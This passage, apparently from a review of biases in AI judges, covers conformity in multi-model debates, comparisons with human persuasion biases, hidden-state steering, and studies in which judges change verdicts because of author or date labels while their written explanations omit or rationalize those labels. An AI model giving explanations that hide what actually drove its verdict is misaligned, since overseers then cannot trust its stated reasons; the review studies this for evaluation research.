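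Shu also reports that 96% of changed verdicts in the debate moved towards the majority. This is weaker evidence of conformity than it seems. There were only two possible verdicts, so a dissenter that corrects a mistake joins the majority whether or not it has seen the other verdicts.

The random verdicts were meant to rule this out, and 90% of changed verdicts moved towards the random majority. But each random verdict had an 82% chance of being "correct", the same rate as the real verdicts, so about 99% of the displayed majorities would favor "correct", leaving out ties. The result could simply mean that judges mostly changed from "incorrect" to "correct". Random panels that favored each verdict equally often would be a better test.

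The judges also differed greatly in how often they changed their verdicts. GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7% of its verdicts after reading the other judges' real verdicts, while Doubao-Seed-1.6 changed 26.1%. Ranking the seven judges by how often they changed gave almost the same order when the verdicts they read were random, so some judges may just be more willing to change a verdict for any reason.

These results come from the easier programs. More than half of the 600 programs dropped out of the analysis because at least one judge, usually Doubao, gave a reply with no extractable verdict, and the judges had disagreed more about those programs. Without Doubao, unanimity still rose from 55% to 95% after one round.

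### Debates that add little evidence

Judges that reread the same material may add little new information for each other. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026), three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat act as a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert. They decide whether a text supports a claim, and each reads the others' arguments before giving a second verdict. The median second-round argument was very close in meaning to the first round's content, at a distance of 0.07, where 0 means the same content.

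The judges' errors were also highly correlated, at 0.86 between the advocate and the expert and 0.52 between the advocate and the skeptic. Applying Kohli's formula to the average correlation across all three pairs gives about 1.3 effective votes. Assigning roles therefore made the judges only slightly less alike.

The debate's accuracy ranged from 4.4 points below to 8.5 points above that of a single GPT-5 mini judge, depending on the dataset. The single judge is a different model, so these differences don't show the effect of debate. When Ji compared the debate with a reasoning model instead, the 8.5-point gain became a 1.3-point loss.

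### Changes of answer among problem solvers

The remaining evidence on accuracy comes mostly from models that solve problems. These models keep or change their own answers, while a judge chooses between answers that others wrote, so the rates may not apply to judges.

*Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024), an early example, found that models became less accurate when several participants all gave the same wrong answer, and that accuracy fell further as the number of participants grew. When the participants gave different answers, adding more of them made little difference.

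Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, separate conformity from other changes of answer in debates among five copies of GPT-4o. The models answered multiple-choice exam questions. For every question where the five disagreed, the researchers had each model reconsider under three conditions: by itself, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning.

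In 37% of 5,200 cases, the model changed its answer when it reconsidered by itself. In 960 (29%) of the 3,277 cases where it kept its answer, it switched to another model's answer after seeing answers without the reasoning behind them. The researchers count only these 960 cases as conformity. In another 487 cases, the model switched only after it also saw the reasoning, which suggests persuasion.

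| Outcome | Changed after seeing answers only | Changed after also seeing reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong to correct | 349 | 146 |
| Correct to wrong | 295 | 166 |
| Wrong to a different wrong answer | 316 | 175 |

Even 29% probably overestimates conformity, because a model that keeps its answer once might change it the next time by chance. On another set of questions, Hao and colleagues sent GPT-4o the same prompt three times without showing it any other answers, and 22% of the pairs of replies disagreed. Testing each model alone several times would give a more reliable count of the cases where its answer is stable.

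Conformity corrected slightly more answers than it made wrong, and explanations from other models did slightly more harm than good. Neither improved the group's decisions. The majority was right on 77.35% of all questions both after a full debate and after each model reconsidered separately, although the debate used 57% more text.

When a model seemed most likely to adopt another answer, telling it to think independently led to fewer harmful changes but also fewer helpful ones, with no clear gain in accuracy. Hiding judges' verdicts from each other could similarly prevent a helpful change when the dissenting judge is wrong.

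### Speaking order in moral debates

Whether a model conforms also depends on when it sees the other verdicts. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash decide who was to blame in 1,000 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum. The models judged people's conduct rather than written answers, and the conflicts have no agreed correct verdict.

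When the models gave their verdicts at the same time and then read each other's, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3% of debates with Claude and 0.6% of those with Gemini. Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28% to 41% of debates.

When the models answered in turn, GPT-4.1 became the most conformist of the three. When it answered after Claude, nearly 90% of debates ended in immediate agreement, compared with 66% when neither had seen the other's verdict. When Claude answered after GPT-4.1, the rate was about 40%, so Claude agreed with GPT-4.1 less often after seeing its verdict than without seeing it.

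The researchers fitted a statistical model to all the debates. The table shows how much an AI model's odds of giving a verdict were multiplied if it had given that verdict in the previous round, and how much they were multiplied for each time another AI model had given it.

| Model | Own previous verdict | Others' verdicts in earlier rounds | Others' verdicts in the same round |
|---|---|---|---|
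| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |

Suppose each model would otherwise have a 20% chance of giving a particular verdict. If another model has just given that verdict in the same round, the chance rises to 70% for GPT-4.1 and 57% for Gemini, but hardly changes for Claude.

GPT-4.1 seems to adopt other judges' verdicts easily before it has given its own, but after that it mostly keeps its verdict. An evaluator can therefore reduce conformity, at least in judges like GPT-4.1, by collecting every judge's verdict before showing any of them. This would help less with Claude, which is more likely to change its verdict to match the others in later rounds.

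The odds ratios don't separate conformity from persuasion, because the models always read each other's explanations as well as their verdicts. The three models are also old, and a newer one, DeepSeek-V3.2, behaved differently from all of them. Its odds of giving a verdict fell by about half if another model had already given that verdict in the same round.

### Does conformity need a speaker?

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, object that tests of peer pressure combine two cues. A prompt in which six peers choose B shows the model that others disagree with it and also repeats the wrong answer six times. The repetition alone might change the model's answer.

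Six small open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, answered multiple-choice questions. Each model then answered the same question again after reading a few added lines of text. These lines contained the wrong answer that the model had given the highest probability. The table shows how often models changed a correct answer.

| Inserted text | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
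| Six lines choosing an option that doesn't exist | 15.2% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| "Person 1: The answer is B", and so on up to six | 57.4% |
| "The answer is B", six times | 66.5% |
| Six named peers, in a conversational tone | 66.8% |
| A panel of six expert professors | 79.4% |

The answer was less persuasive when attributed to numbered people than when given without a source. Only attributing it to the expert panel made it clearly more persuasive, by 13 points. On this view, only 13 points of the 79% conformity to experts that a benchmark reports are due to the experts.

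This is a good argument for including the control, but it doesn't show that social cues are unimportant. Even without a named source, the sentence is still part of the prompt, and the model may treat it as a correction from the prompt's writer. In a smaller test with two of the models, the bare statement changed 97% of correct answers, but only 52% when the researchers labeled the same text an unrelated random string. The apparent source of a statement evidently affects the models' answers, even when nobody is named. Hu and Qu accept that models may treat the repeated answer as evidence, which would make the effect informational.

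The unusual block of text seems to disrupt these small models whatever it contains, so some of the 66.5% may not come from following the inserted answer. When the six lines gave the correct answer, models that had already chosen it still switched to a wrong one in 26% of cases.

Some evidence also suggests an effect that repetition can't explain. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), four of six models tended to conform more when voting was public. If only the repeated answer mattered, who can see the vote shouldn't make a difference. Asch similarly found that students conformed less when they wrote their answers down, but the similarity doesn't mean that the models want to fit in.

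The size of the effect in Hu and Qu's test is probably a poor guide to its size in judges. The 2026 language models that compared answers changed few verdicts after reading an invented claim about what the majority chose, and they wrote an explanation before giving a verdict, while Hu and Qu's models picked an option immediately. The test is more useful for choosing a remedy. If judges are influenced mostly by the text of a verdict, hiding the other judges' names will do little, and the evaluator would have to withhold the verdicts.

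### Agents that yield but still represent their first view

A judge that changes its verdict may have abandoned its original view, or it may still hold information that supports that view. In *Silent Dissent* (October 2026), Ni and Zou looked for such information inside four open models. The models answered factual questions rather than judging answers.

Each question requires an unstated intermediate fact. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is, a model must first identify the country as Spain. After the model answered correctly, three scripted peers gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. The model then answered again, and the researchers used a technique that translates its internal activity into a ranked list of words to check whether "Spain" was in the top 100.

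The table covers only models that adopted the peers' answer. The signal is how many percentage points more often the original intermediate fact ranked in the top 100 than an unrelated fact did. In a second version of the test, the researchers hid the model's own first answer from it.

| Model | Gave in | Signal | Gave in, own answer hidden | Signal, own answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 85 | 89% | 43 |
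| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 24 | 36% | 37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 22 | 73% | 29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 3 | 71% | 25 |

All four models still represented the original fact to some degree when they gave the majority's answer, though for Llama the signal was negligible unless its first answer was hidden. Models can therefore end a debate in agreement without their internal representations fully reflecting it.

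This doesn't show that the models privately believed their first answer. They may identify Spain again whenever they read the question, even if they then follow the peers. In the two Qwen models, the retained fact could still affect the answer. Artificially strengthening it restored the original answer in 41% of cases for the smaller model and 19% for the larger one, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated fact. This had no effect in Gemma or Llama.

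How often a model conformed depended heavily on whether it could see its own first answer. Hiding that answer raised the conformity rate from 8% to 89% for Qwen3.5-4B but lowered it from 90% to 71% for Llama. Evaluators who run debates among judges should therefore report whether each judge can see its own earlier verdict, since the same judges might conform rarely in one set-up and often in another.

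Ni and Zou also counted the answers the models represented internally instead of the ones they stated. In the first round of unscripted debates, this made group decisions less accurate for all four models, by 2 to 8 points.

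## Comparison with human judgment biases

Psychologists applied terms such as "bandwagon effect" to people long before anyone tested AI judges. A judge and a person can make the same choice for different reasons, so using the same term for both doesn't show that they have the same bias. Suppose a citation to a book leads both to pick an answer that wrongly calls 3.11 larger than 3.8. The person may trust the book to avoid the effort of comparing the decimals, while the judge may have learned in training that graders tend to like references.

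A bias in AI judges should match a human bias in three ways before we call them the same. The cue should move people and AI judges in the same direction, the same conditions (such as having a reason to think carefully) should strengthen or weaken the effect, and a similar process should produce it. Most tests of AI judges address only direction, which is the easiest to measure. Conditions and process matter when choosing a remedy, because a method that reduces the bias in people, such as raising the stakes, may have no effect on an AI judge whose bias works differently.

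### Experiments on people

*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) tested when people rely on a source's expertise instead of its arguments. In the study, 145 students at the University of Missouri heard a recorded proposal that seniors should have to pass an exam in their main subject. It gave either eight strong arguments, with statistics and other data, or eight weak ones, with quotations and personal opinions. Half of the students were told that the proposal came from a commission chaired by a Princeton professor, and the other half that it came from a high school class. Half also believed the exam might start the next year, when it would affect them, and the rest that it might start in ten years.

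The table shows the students' average attitudes to the exam on a standardized scale, where higher numbers are more favorable. Students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

| Possible start of the exam | Strong arguments, expert source | Strong arguments, school class | Weak arguments, expert source | Weak arguments, school class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
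| In ten years | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

For students whom the exam could affect, strong arguments raised the average by about 1.1 and an expert source raised it by only 0.1. For the other students, strong arguments raised it by about 0.3 and an expert source by 0.7. Petty and colleagues conclude that people use expertise as a shortcut when they have little reason to think the arguments through. But the difference in the effect of expertise between the two groups only narrowly reached statistical significance.

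Chaiken (1980) found a similar effect for likable speakers. Participants with little at stake changed their opinions more after one argument from a likable speaker than after five from an unlikable one. For participants with more at stake, the five arguments were slightly more persuasive. Petty and colleagues object to varying the number of arguments, because a listener can notice that there are many without considering whether they are good. AI judges that favor detailed wrong answers might likewise be responding to the amount of detail without assessing its quality.

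The dilution effect is a different kind of error, in which irrelevant facts weaken the judgments people draw from relevant ones. *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) describes the original experiments by Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley. People who learned only that a student studied 3 or 31 hours a week drew strong conclusions about the student's grades. They moved their predictions towards the average when they also learned, for example, how many plants the student kept.

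Tetlock and Boettger ran similar tests with 160 students and found that having to justify a prediction to others made the dilution stronger. It also made the students respond more to additional relevant facts. They seem to have used more information of every kind without getting better at telling which was useful.

Researchers disagree about why dilution happens. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* traces part of it to the everyday assumption that whatever people tell us is relevant. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue that irrelevant details cause dilution when they make someone seem a less typical example of a category, such as lazy students. On this account, irrelevant details that fit the category well can remove or reverse the effect.

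The affect heuristic is a shortcut in which people judge something by how they feel about it. In a 2000 study by Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, people who read that a technology such as nuclear power had large benefits tended to rate its risks lower, although they had read nothing new about the risks. Time pressure strengthened the tendency to rate riskier things as less useful.

### What these findings predict for judges

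If judges share the dilution effect, an irrelevant remark should push their confidence towards 50%. After reading that Assistant B loves pasta, a typed decision model might still choose the correct answer but be less sure of it, and the robustness rate would stay the same. Newer judges may therefore still be subject to dilution, even though such remarks change few of their verdicts. Researchers could test this by checking whether the probabilities move towards 50% whichever assistant the remark describes. They could also check whether the shift is larger when the judge has to give an explanation, as it is when people have to justify a prediction.

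CALM's tests of emotional tone only loosely resemble experiments on the affect heuristic. Those experiments vary how people feel about the thing they are judging, while CALM's rewrites change how the writer seems to feel. A person might mark down an angry answer because it is unpleasant to read. An AI judge could mark it down without feeling anything, because it has learned that AI assistants shouldn't sound angry.

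Newer evidence makes it less likely that the rewrites are simply worse answers. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) repeats the tone test on audited items. After angry rewrites, GPT-5.6 kept 9% of its verdicts on both the full set and the audited items. After sad rewrites, Claude Opus kept 42% on the full set and 43% on the audited items. Judges therefore seem to react to tone, but these results don't show whether they do so for the same reason as people.

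Personal involvement has no obvious equivalent in AI judges, because they have nothing at stake in the verdict. Reasoning time may be the closest match, but the tests of reasoning models gave mixed results on whether it makes judges more robust.

### Famous experiments in the training data

One way to compare models with people is to give both the same task. In an early and influential example, *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave the language model GPT-3 twelve short written problems, many from well-known experiments. In one, GPT-3 read a description of an outspoken, politically active woman called Linda and had to choose whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also an active feminist. GPT-3 chose the second option, as people often do, even though it can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank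 teller. GPT-3 solved six of the twelve problems, and people commonly make the same errors it made on the other six.

GPT-3's training data may have included these problems, along with the answers that people usually give. Researchers call this contamination. A model could reproduce a human error by repeating text about it, even if it has no tendency to make that error on new problems.

To look for this, Binz and Schulz altered the problems slightly. In one, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the solver must pick the cards that could disprove the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. GPT-3 correctly picked A and 7, although most people pick A and 4. When they listed the cards as 4, 7, A and K, GPT-3 picked A and K, which is neither right nor the usual human mistake.

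The researchers also changed a puzzle about the prices of a bat and a ball, so that the bat costs $1.00 more than the bat. GPT-3 still priced the ball at $0.10, the usual wrong answer to the original puzzle. This is weaker evidence of memorization, since many people would take the repeated word for a typing error and answer the original question too. An altered problem is most informative when researchers also give it to people.

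Another solution is to have a program generate problems that no text contains. Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 more than 13,000 choices between gambles. In a further analysis of selected pairs of gambles, it showed three of the six biases that Kahneman and Tversky had found in people. For example, it preferred a certain gain to a risky one with a slightly higher expected value. In a game that required learning from experience, people deliberately tried unfamiliar options, but GPT-3 showed no sign of doing so.

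Contamination can also affect tests of judges. Lukassen and colleagues warn that their judges may have seen some of CALM's items in training, because all of them are public. A judge that had learned the datasets' preferred answers would look more accurate than it is, and probably more robust. It might also recognize a sentence about what 90% of people believe as a typical bias test. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 dismissed such a claim, it may have been reasoning soundly or just recognizing the test. New questions with reworded cues would help distinguish the two.

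### Pairs of prompts with and without a trigger

More recent studies compare a model's answers with and without something meant to trigger a bias. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B this way for four families of bias. Triggers such as an irrelevant high number before an estimate moved the models' answers by an average of 3 to 8 points on a scale from 0 to 100%. When the models compared two answers, 30% to 66% of their choices depended on the order of the answers. On survey questions, they picked the option listed first in 77% to 79% of cases, compared with 37% expected by chance.

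These results show that the models make systematic errors, but not that the errors are like people's, because Huang and colleagues define bias as a deviation from a correct answer and don't test people. The average for estimates also combines several biases that could push answers in different directions. Warnings in the prompt greatly reduced the models' preference for the first option but made their errors in estimates and decisions worse.

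Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (*Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, 2026) tested whether a biased message from a user makes a model's later choices more biased. They tested eight models on nine biases, including the bandwagon effect. Each model made a pair of numerical decisions, one with neutral wording and one with wording meant to trigger a bias. It did this with no earlier message, after a neutral message, and after a message in which the user showed one of the nine biases. The table shows the average strength of the biases in four of the eight models, where 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum.

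| Model | No message | Neutral message | Biased message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 |

Compared with no message, biased user messages strengthened bias in six of the eight models, and neutral messages did so in seven. In six of the eight, a biased message produced less bias than a neutral one. Without the neutral message as a comparison, the increase would have seemed to come from the users' biases. The models also didn't pick up the particular bias that the user showed. For instance, a message that followed the crowd strengthened the bandwagon effect no more than messages with other biases did.

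The strength measure is less suited to comparing models with people because it ignores direction. It treats a model that reacts to a trigger in the opposite way to people as just as biased as one that reacts in the same way. Less stable answers would also raise the average, so an earlier message may have made the models more erratic rather than more like people.

### Labels that name a human or an AI as the author

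In *Label Effects*, an ACL conference paper, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave people and AI judges the same task and recorded what each attended to. They took 150 health questions, each with one answer by a health professional and one by GPT-4o, and labeled the answers as written by a human or by an AI. Half of the labels were false. Forty people without medical training each rated their trust in 12 answers, from 1 to 5, while a camera tracked their eyes. Eight language models also rated the answers.

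People rated answers 3.80 on average with a human label and 3.67 with an AI label. All eight models also gave higher ratings to answers with a human label, although not every difference was statistically significant. People and models both preferred the answers that GPT-4o had actually written, which people rated 3.85, compared with 3.62 for the professionals' answers. The AI label therefore lowered trust in the answers that both groups otherwise rated higher.

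People looked more at the label when it was "human" and more at the answer when the label was "AI". Sun and colleagues compared this with the attention weights of six open models, which show how strongly a model draws on each part of its input. The models gave more weight per word or word fragment to the label than to the answer, and the difference was larger for "human" labels. The researchers conclude that people and AI judges both use the label as a shortcut.

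The match in ratings is much stronger evidence than the match in attention. A label is only a few words long, and many words in a health answer matter little, so a high average weight on the label isn't surprising. The researchers also tried a label containing only the meaningless text "[TAG]", and it drew the most attention. Attention to a label therefore doesn't show that the model relies on its content. A model also processes every word of an answer whatever the label, whereas a person who looks less at the answer takes in less of it. Sun and colleagues caution that gaze and attention weights don't correspond directly.

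People's reactions may also include processes that models lack. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) measured physical responses as well as gaze and found that a measure of heart-rate variability was higher when people read information with an AI label.

### Where people follow a label and models don't

*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) found a clear difference between people and models. In the study, 505 people rated how logical news comments were on a scale from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice just because it is traditional. Each person read comments with one of four labels or with no label. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments.

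People rated fallacious comments 3.35 on average when they were labeled as human-written, 2.53 when labeled as AI-written, and 2.40 when unlabeled. The labels hardly affected ratings of sound comments. People also finished about three minutes sooner when the comments were labeled as written by a human, with or without AI assistance. Both results fit the idea that people examine arguments less carefully when they trust the source.

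The models' ratings hardly depended on the label. A test across all the labels found a small overall effect, but no significant difference between any two of them. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also among the models that trusted health answers more when they were labeled as human, so the difference can't be explained only by some models reacting to labels and others not.

The results may differ because the studies asked different questions. Sun and colleagues asked how trustworthy an answer was, while Nahar and colleagues asked the models only about logic. A label, like a credential, is more useful for judging a health claim that the reader can't check than an argument that the reader can examine. The models seem to have made this distinction better than the people did. Asking the models how much they trust the writers of the news comments would test this explanation, since people trusted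 the supposedly human writers more.

People and models also missed different fallacies. People were relatively lenient towards hasty generalizations, while the models were more lenient towards appeals to nature and tradition. A shared tendency to take shortcuts doesn't predict this difference, though the models may just have learned from different examples.

### Citations as a test of likeness

Source labels shift trust in the same direction for AI judges and people, which is the best evidence that the judges share human biases. Sun and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that training could pass human shortcuts on to judges. This is plausible because models learn from text that people wrote and from people's preferences between answers.

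Learning from human text could also lead models to give similar answers to people's without reaching them in the same way. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) compares how people and models decide whom to trust, for example with a loan or a babysitting job. Both generally trusted competent and honest people more. But the models' judgments were more extreme and consistent, and the models assessed competence and honesty separately, as textbook accounts of trust do. People tended to merge these qualities into a general impression of a good person.

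Citations are harder to compare because AI judges' reaction to them has changed. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* that fake references sway both human and AI judges, apparently toward the answers that include them. The 2026 judges penalize such references, so if the human results still hold, newer judges now react in the opposite way from people. So at least for invented citations, we can't assume that an AI judge has a bias because people have it.

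Despite the reversal, people and AI judges could still be alike in giving less credit to unreliable sources, but differ in how they interpret an unfamiliar citation. In the experiment by Petty and colleagues, students who heard weak arguments from the school class were less favorable to the exam than students who heard no recording, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. An AI judge that treats an odd reference as a sign of an unreliable writer might be reacting similarly.

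If so, the penalty should shrink when a judge has good reasons for its verdict apart from the citation, just as expertise mattered less to students who considered the arguments carefully. The results so far suggest otherwise. Citations on the better answer changed many verdicts that typed decision models had given with high confidence. This is only weak evidence against a similarity to human judgment, since a judge can be confident without having examined the answers closely.

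A direct comparison would give people and AI judges the same answers with real references, invented references or none. Some people would earn a bonus for correct verdicts, and some AI judges would receive a reference solution. The people would also need to know that an AI wrote the answers, because they may have learned to distrust references from AI. If the bonus reduced the effect of citations on people and the reference solution reduced it on AI judges, that would be stronger evidence of a shared bias than finding only that citations shift both groups' verdicts in the same direction.

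## What happens inside a swayed judge, and what it admits

Verdicts alone can't show how a cue works, so researchers have also examined the numbers a judge computes before its verdict and the reasons it writes to support that verdict.

### Hidden states and directions

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. The model's layers revise this list in turn, and each layer's output is called a hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B, each of the 32 layers produces 4,096 numbers per token.

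Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. A plain answer gives (2, 5), and the same answer with a cue gives (3, 3), so the cue moved the state by (1, −2). If the cue moves the states for many answers in roughly this direction, a researcher can use a technique called steering, which adds the same change to the state for an answer without the cue, turning (4, 6) into (5, 4), and see whether the score changes.

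Xu and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B while it scored answers from 1 to 10:

1. The judge scores the same answer with and without a cue. At every layer, the researchers record the hidden state of the last token before the score.
2. They keep the pairs in which the cue moved the score by at least two points in the expected direction.
3. They subtract the plain state from the state with the cue, and summarize the differences for each type of cue as a direction v. One method takes the direction in which the differences vary most. Another finds the boundary that best separates plain states from those with a cue.
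4. While the judge scores other answers, they replace the hidden state h at one layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength, and let the later layers run as usual.

A single direction captures only part of a cue's effect. For the five cues analyzed, the main direction accounts for 39% to 47% of the variation in the differences, and the top five directions together account for 83% to 89%. The directions for different cues are hard to tell apart in early layers but clearly distinct in later ones.

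### Adding and subtracting a direction

The table shows how many points scores moved on the 10-point scale when the researchers added an unfavorable cue to the text or a direction to the hidden state. The random directions had the same strength as the cue's own direction.

| Unfavorable cue | Cue in the text | Its own direction | Another cue's direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Citation needed" marks | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
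| Reviewers' disapproval | 1.66 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Extremist author | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| No human review | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Adding a cue's direction to the judge's hidden state lowers scores even when the text contains no cue. The shift is about twice as large as the one the cue itself causes, because the researchers chose the strength that gave the largest shift without producing too many invalid scores or changing the ranking of answers too much. Adding a random direction has much less effect, so disturbing the hidden state doesn't by itself explain the drop.

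Another cue's direction has an intermediate effect, which suggests that the directions share a component that lowers scores and that each also has a component of its own. The evidence is weaker for the citation marks, because the figure for their own direction seems to come from a different layer and method than the figure for the other cues' directions.

Subtracting a direction only partly undid the cue's effect. For the three cues tested, it closed 52% to 62% of the gap between the scores with and without the cue, or 45% to 54% when the researchers estimated the direction from other answers. Having a language model rewrite the answer to neutralize the cue closed only 9% to 15%. This is surprisingly little, since deleting a note about reviewers would restore the original text and therefore the original score.

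Xu and colleagues conclude that these directions are sufficient to change scores, but not that cues usually change scores through them. Subtracting a direction provides some evidence about how cues usually work, because it removes part of an effect that a real cue produced. But subtraction might also raise the score of any answer, with or without a cue. Trying it on answers without a cue would test this, since their scores should hardly change if subtraction removes only the cue's effect.

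The results also provide little evidence about invented citations, which newer judges penalize, because the authority cue in the steering tests was a complaint about missing citations. The only favorable cue was a note that the answer had been carefully revised. The researchers mapped hidden states in two other open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B, and found partly similar directions, but they report steering results only for Llama.

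### Predicting when a score will drop

A hidden state can contain a cue that doesn't affect the score. A classifier using Llama's hidden states could tell almost perfectly whether an answer had an unfavorable cue, with an AUC of 0.97. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random answer with the cue above a random answer without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

Predicting whether the cue will lower the score by at least a point is harder. A simple predictor based on the cue directions reached an AUC of 0.82 on three benchmarks it was not trained on. GPT-4o mini, which read only the text, reached 0.62 on these benchmarks and 0.63 on the full test set.

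The comparison gives the hidden states an advantage, because the predictor learned from examples of Llama's own scores, while GPT-4o mini had to guess, without training, how an unspecified judge would react. A text classifier trained on the same examples might do much better than GPT-4o mini. The three benchmarks contained new questions but the same seven types of cue, so we don't know whether the predictor would work for an unfamiliar cue.

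### Explanations that leave out the label

In the steering tests, Llama wrote only a score. When a judge also explains its verdict, an auditor could check whether the explanation mentions the cue. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested how often explanations mention it. Six judges compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair, the prompt gave both texts invented labels for their source or date, or for the author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. The researchers then swapped the labels and asked again.

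The shift is the change in how often the judge picked the first text. For example, if a judge picks it in 60 of 100 pairs when the label is 2025 and in 30 when it is 1950, the shift is 30 points. At least 30 verdicts changed, and more if some changed in the opposite direction. The average size of the shift was about 18 points for factual answers and 23 for stories, but only 10% of explanations for factual answers and 2% for stories mentioned the label. The table shows some of the individual results.

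| Judge and texts | Label | Shift towards the first-named label | Explanations that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, factual answers | Expert or unknown source | 18 | 0% |
| GPT-4o, factual answers | 2025 or 1950 | 30 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, factual answers | 2025 or 1950 | 37 | 46% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, stories | 2025 or 1950 | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B, stories | Educated or uneducated author | 74 | 13% |
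| Qwen3 235B, factual answers | Black or white author | −3 | 46% |

The averages combine judges that differed widely. On factual answers, Gemma mentioned the labels in about 23% of its explanations and Qwen in 30%, but the other four judges did so in only about 1% (calculated from the published rates). For stories, even Gemma and Qwen rarely mentioned them.

Comparing the average shift with the average rate of mentions exaggerates the problem, because the rate of mentions includes explanations for verdicts that the label didn't affect. If a label changed 18% of verdicts, a judge that mentioned it only in those cases would still leave it out of most explanations. This objection doesn't apply to the zeros in the table. GPT-4o changed at least 30 verdicts when the dates were swapped but didn't mention the dates in any explanation.

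The format may also encourage omissions. The prompt asks for the choice first and then a brief reason, so the judge has already committed to a verdict when it starts to explain. A short reason can't include everything that mattered. The researchers didn't ask the judges whether the labels had affected them, so a judge that didn't mention the labels wasn't denying their influence.

### New reasons for the same verdict

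Tapwal and colleagues studied what judges' explanations contain. They had five small open models compare two summaries of a document, both written by the same language model with the same content in different words. The researchers labeled one summary as the work of a language model and the other as that of an older summarization program, then swapped the labels or replaced them with uninformative badges.

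The explanation usually changed even when the verdict stayed the same. If a judge gives different reasons for the same verdict, it probably didn't need at least some of them to reach it. The researchers call this rationalization, which means giving an explanation that sounds convincing but cites reasons that didn't produce the verdict.

The size of the change is doubtful, however. The reported distances between explanations, 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, would make them closer to opposites than to unrelated texts, even though both explanations compare the same summaries. The figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than a threshold, which the study also defines.

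The evidence that explanations lean towards the label is also weak. An automatic scorer classified up to 43% of Mistral 7B's explanations as closer to the label's description than to the opposite one. But the scorer could classify an explanation unrelated to the labels as closer to either description, and the study doesn't report this percentage for explanations written without labels.

The verdicts provide clearer evidence. The judges first compared the summaries with the labels swapped, then learned the correct labels. Between 76% and 85% changed their verdict, although the summaries were equally good and their text hadn't changed. Some might have changed their verdict after any request to look again, but the study didn't test this.

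The researchers reduced these changes to between 5% and 22% by having the judge collect evidence before choosing. The judge first wrote notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, with quotations, and then had to base its scores and verdict on those notes alone. When they saw no labels, judges using this method declared most pairs ties, while judges that chose directly almost never declared a tie. Part of the improvement may therefore come from avoiding arbitrary choices between equal summaries.

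Just telling judges to consider the four criteria didn't have the same benefit. When one summary had a more assertive tone, its share of verdicts rose by 8 to 14 points with the criteria alone, 4 to 11 points with no criteria and at most 2 points with the evidence-first method. A judge that gives a more structured explanation can therefore be easier to sway.

### Cues that judges openly praise

Some explanations do reveal what influenced the verdict. Ye and colleagues call an influence explicit if the judge gives the cue as a reason and implicit if it doesn't. In their case studies, a judge praised fake citations, which made them an explicit influence. Knowing that an answer had been revised was an implicit influence, because the judge scored the revised answer higher when it could also see the earlier draft but never mentioned the revision in its explanation.

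Across the full test, seeing the draft raised the average score for four of the six judges, by 0.09 to 0.17 points, and lowered it for the other two, by 0.24 and 0.29.

Judges may mention citations more readily than an author's age because a citation is part of the answer and normally counts as a strength, while age is harder to present as a reason. If so, judges would mention the cues that sound like legitimate reasons and omit those that an auditor would most want to know about. Qwen often mentions education and ethnicity, so this pattern can't hold for every judge.

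### Asking a judge about its own bias

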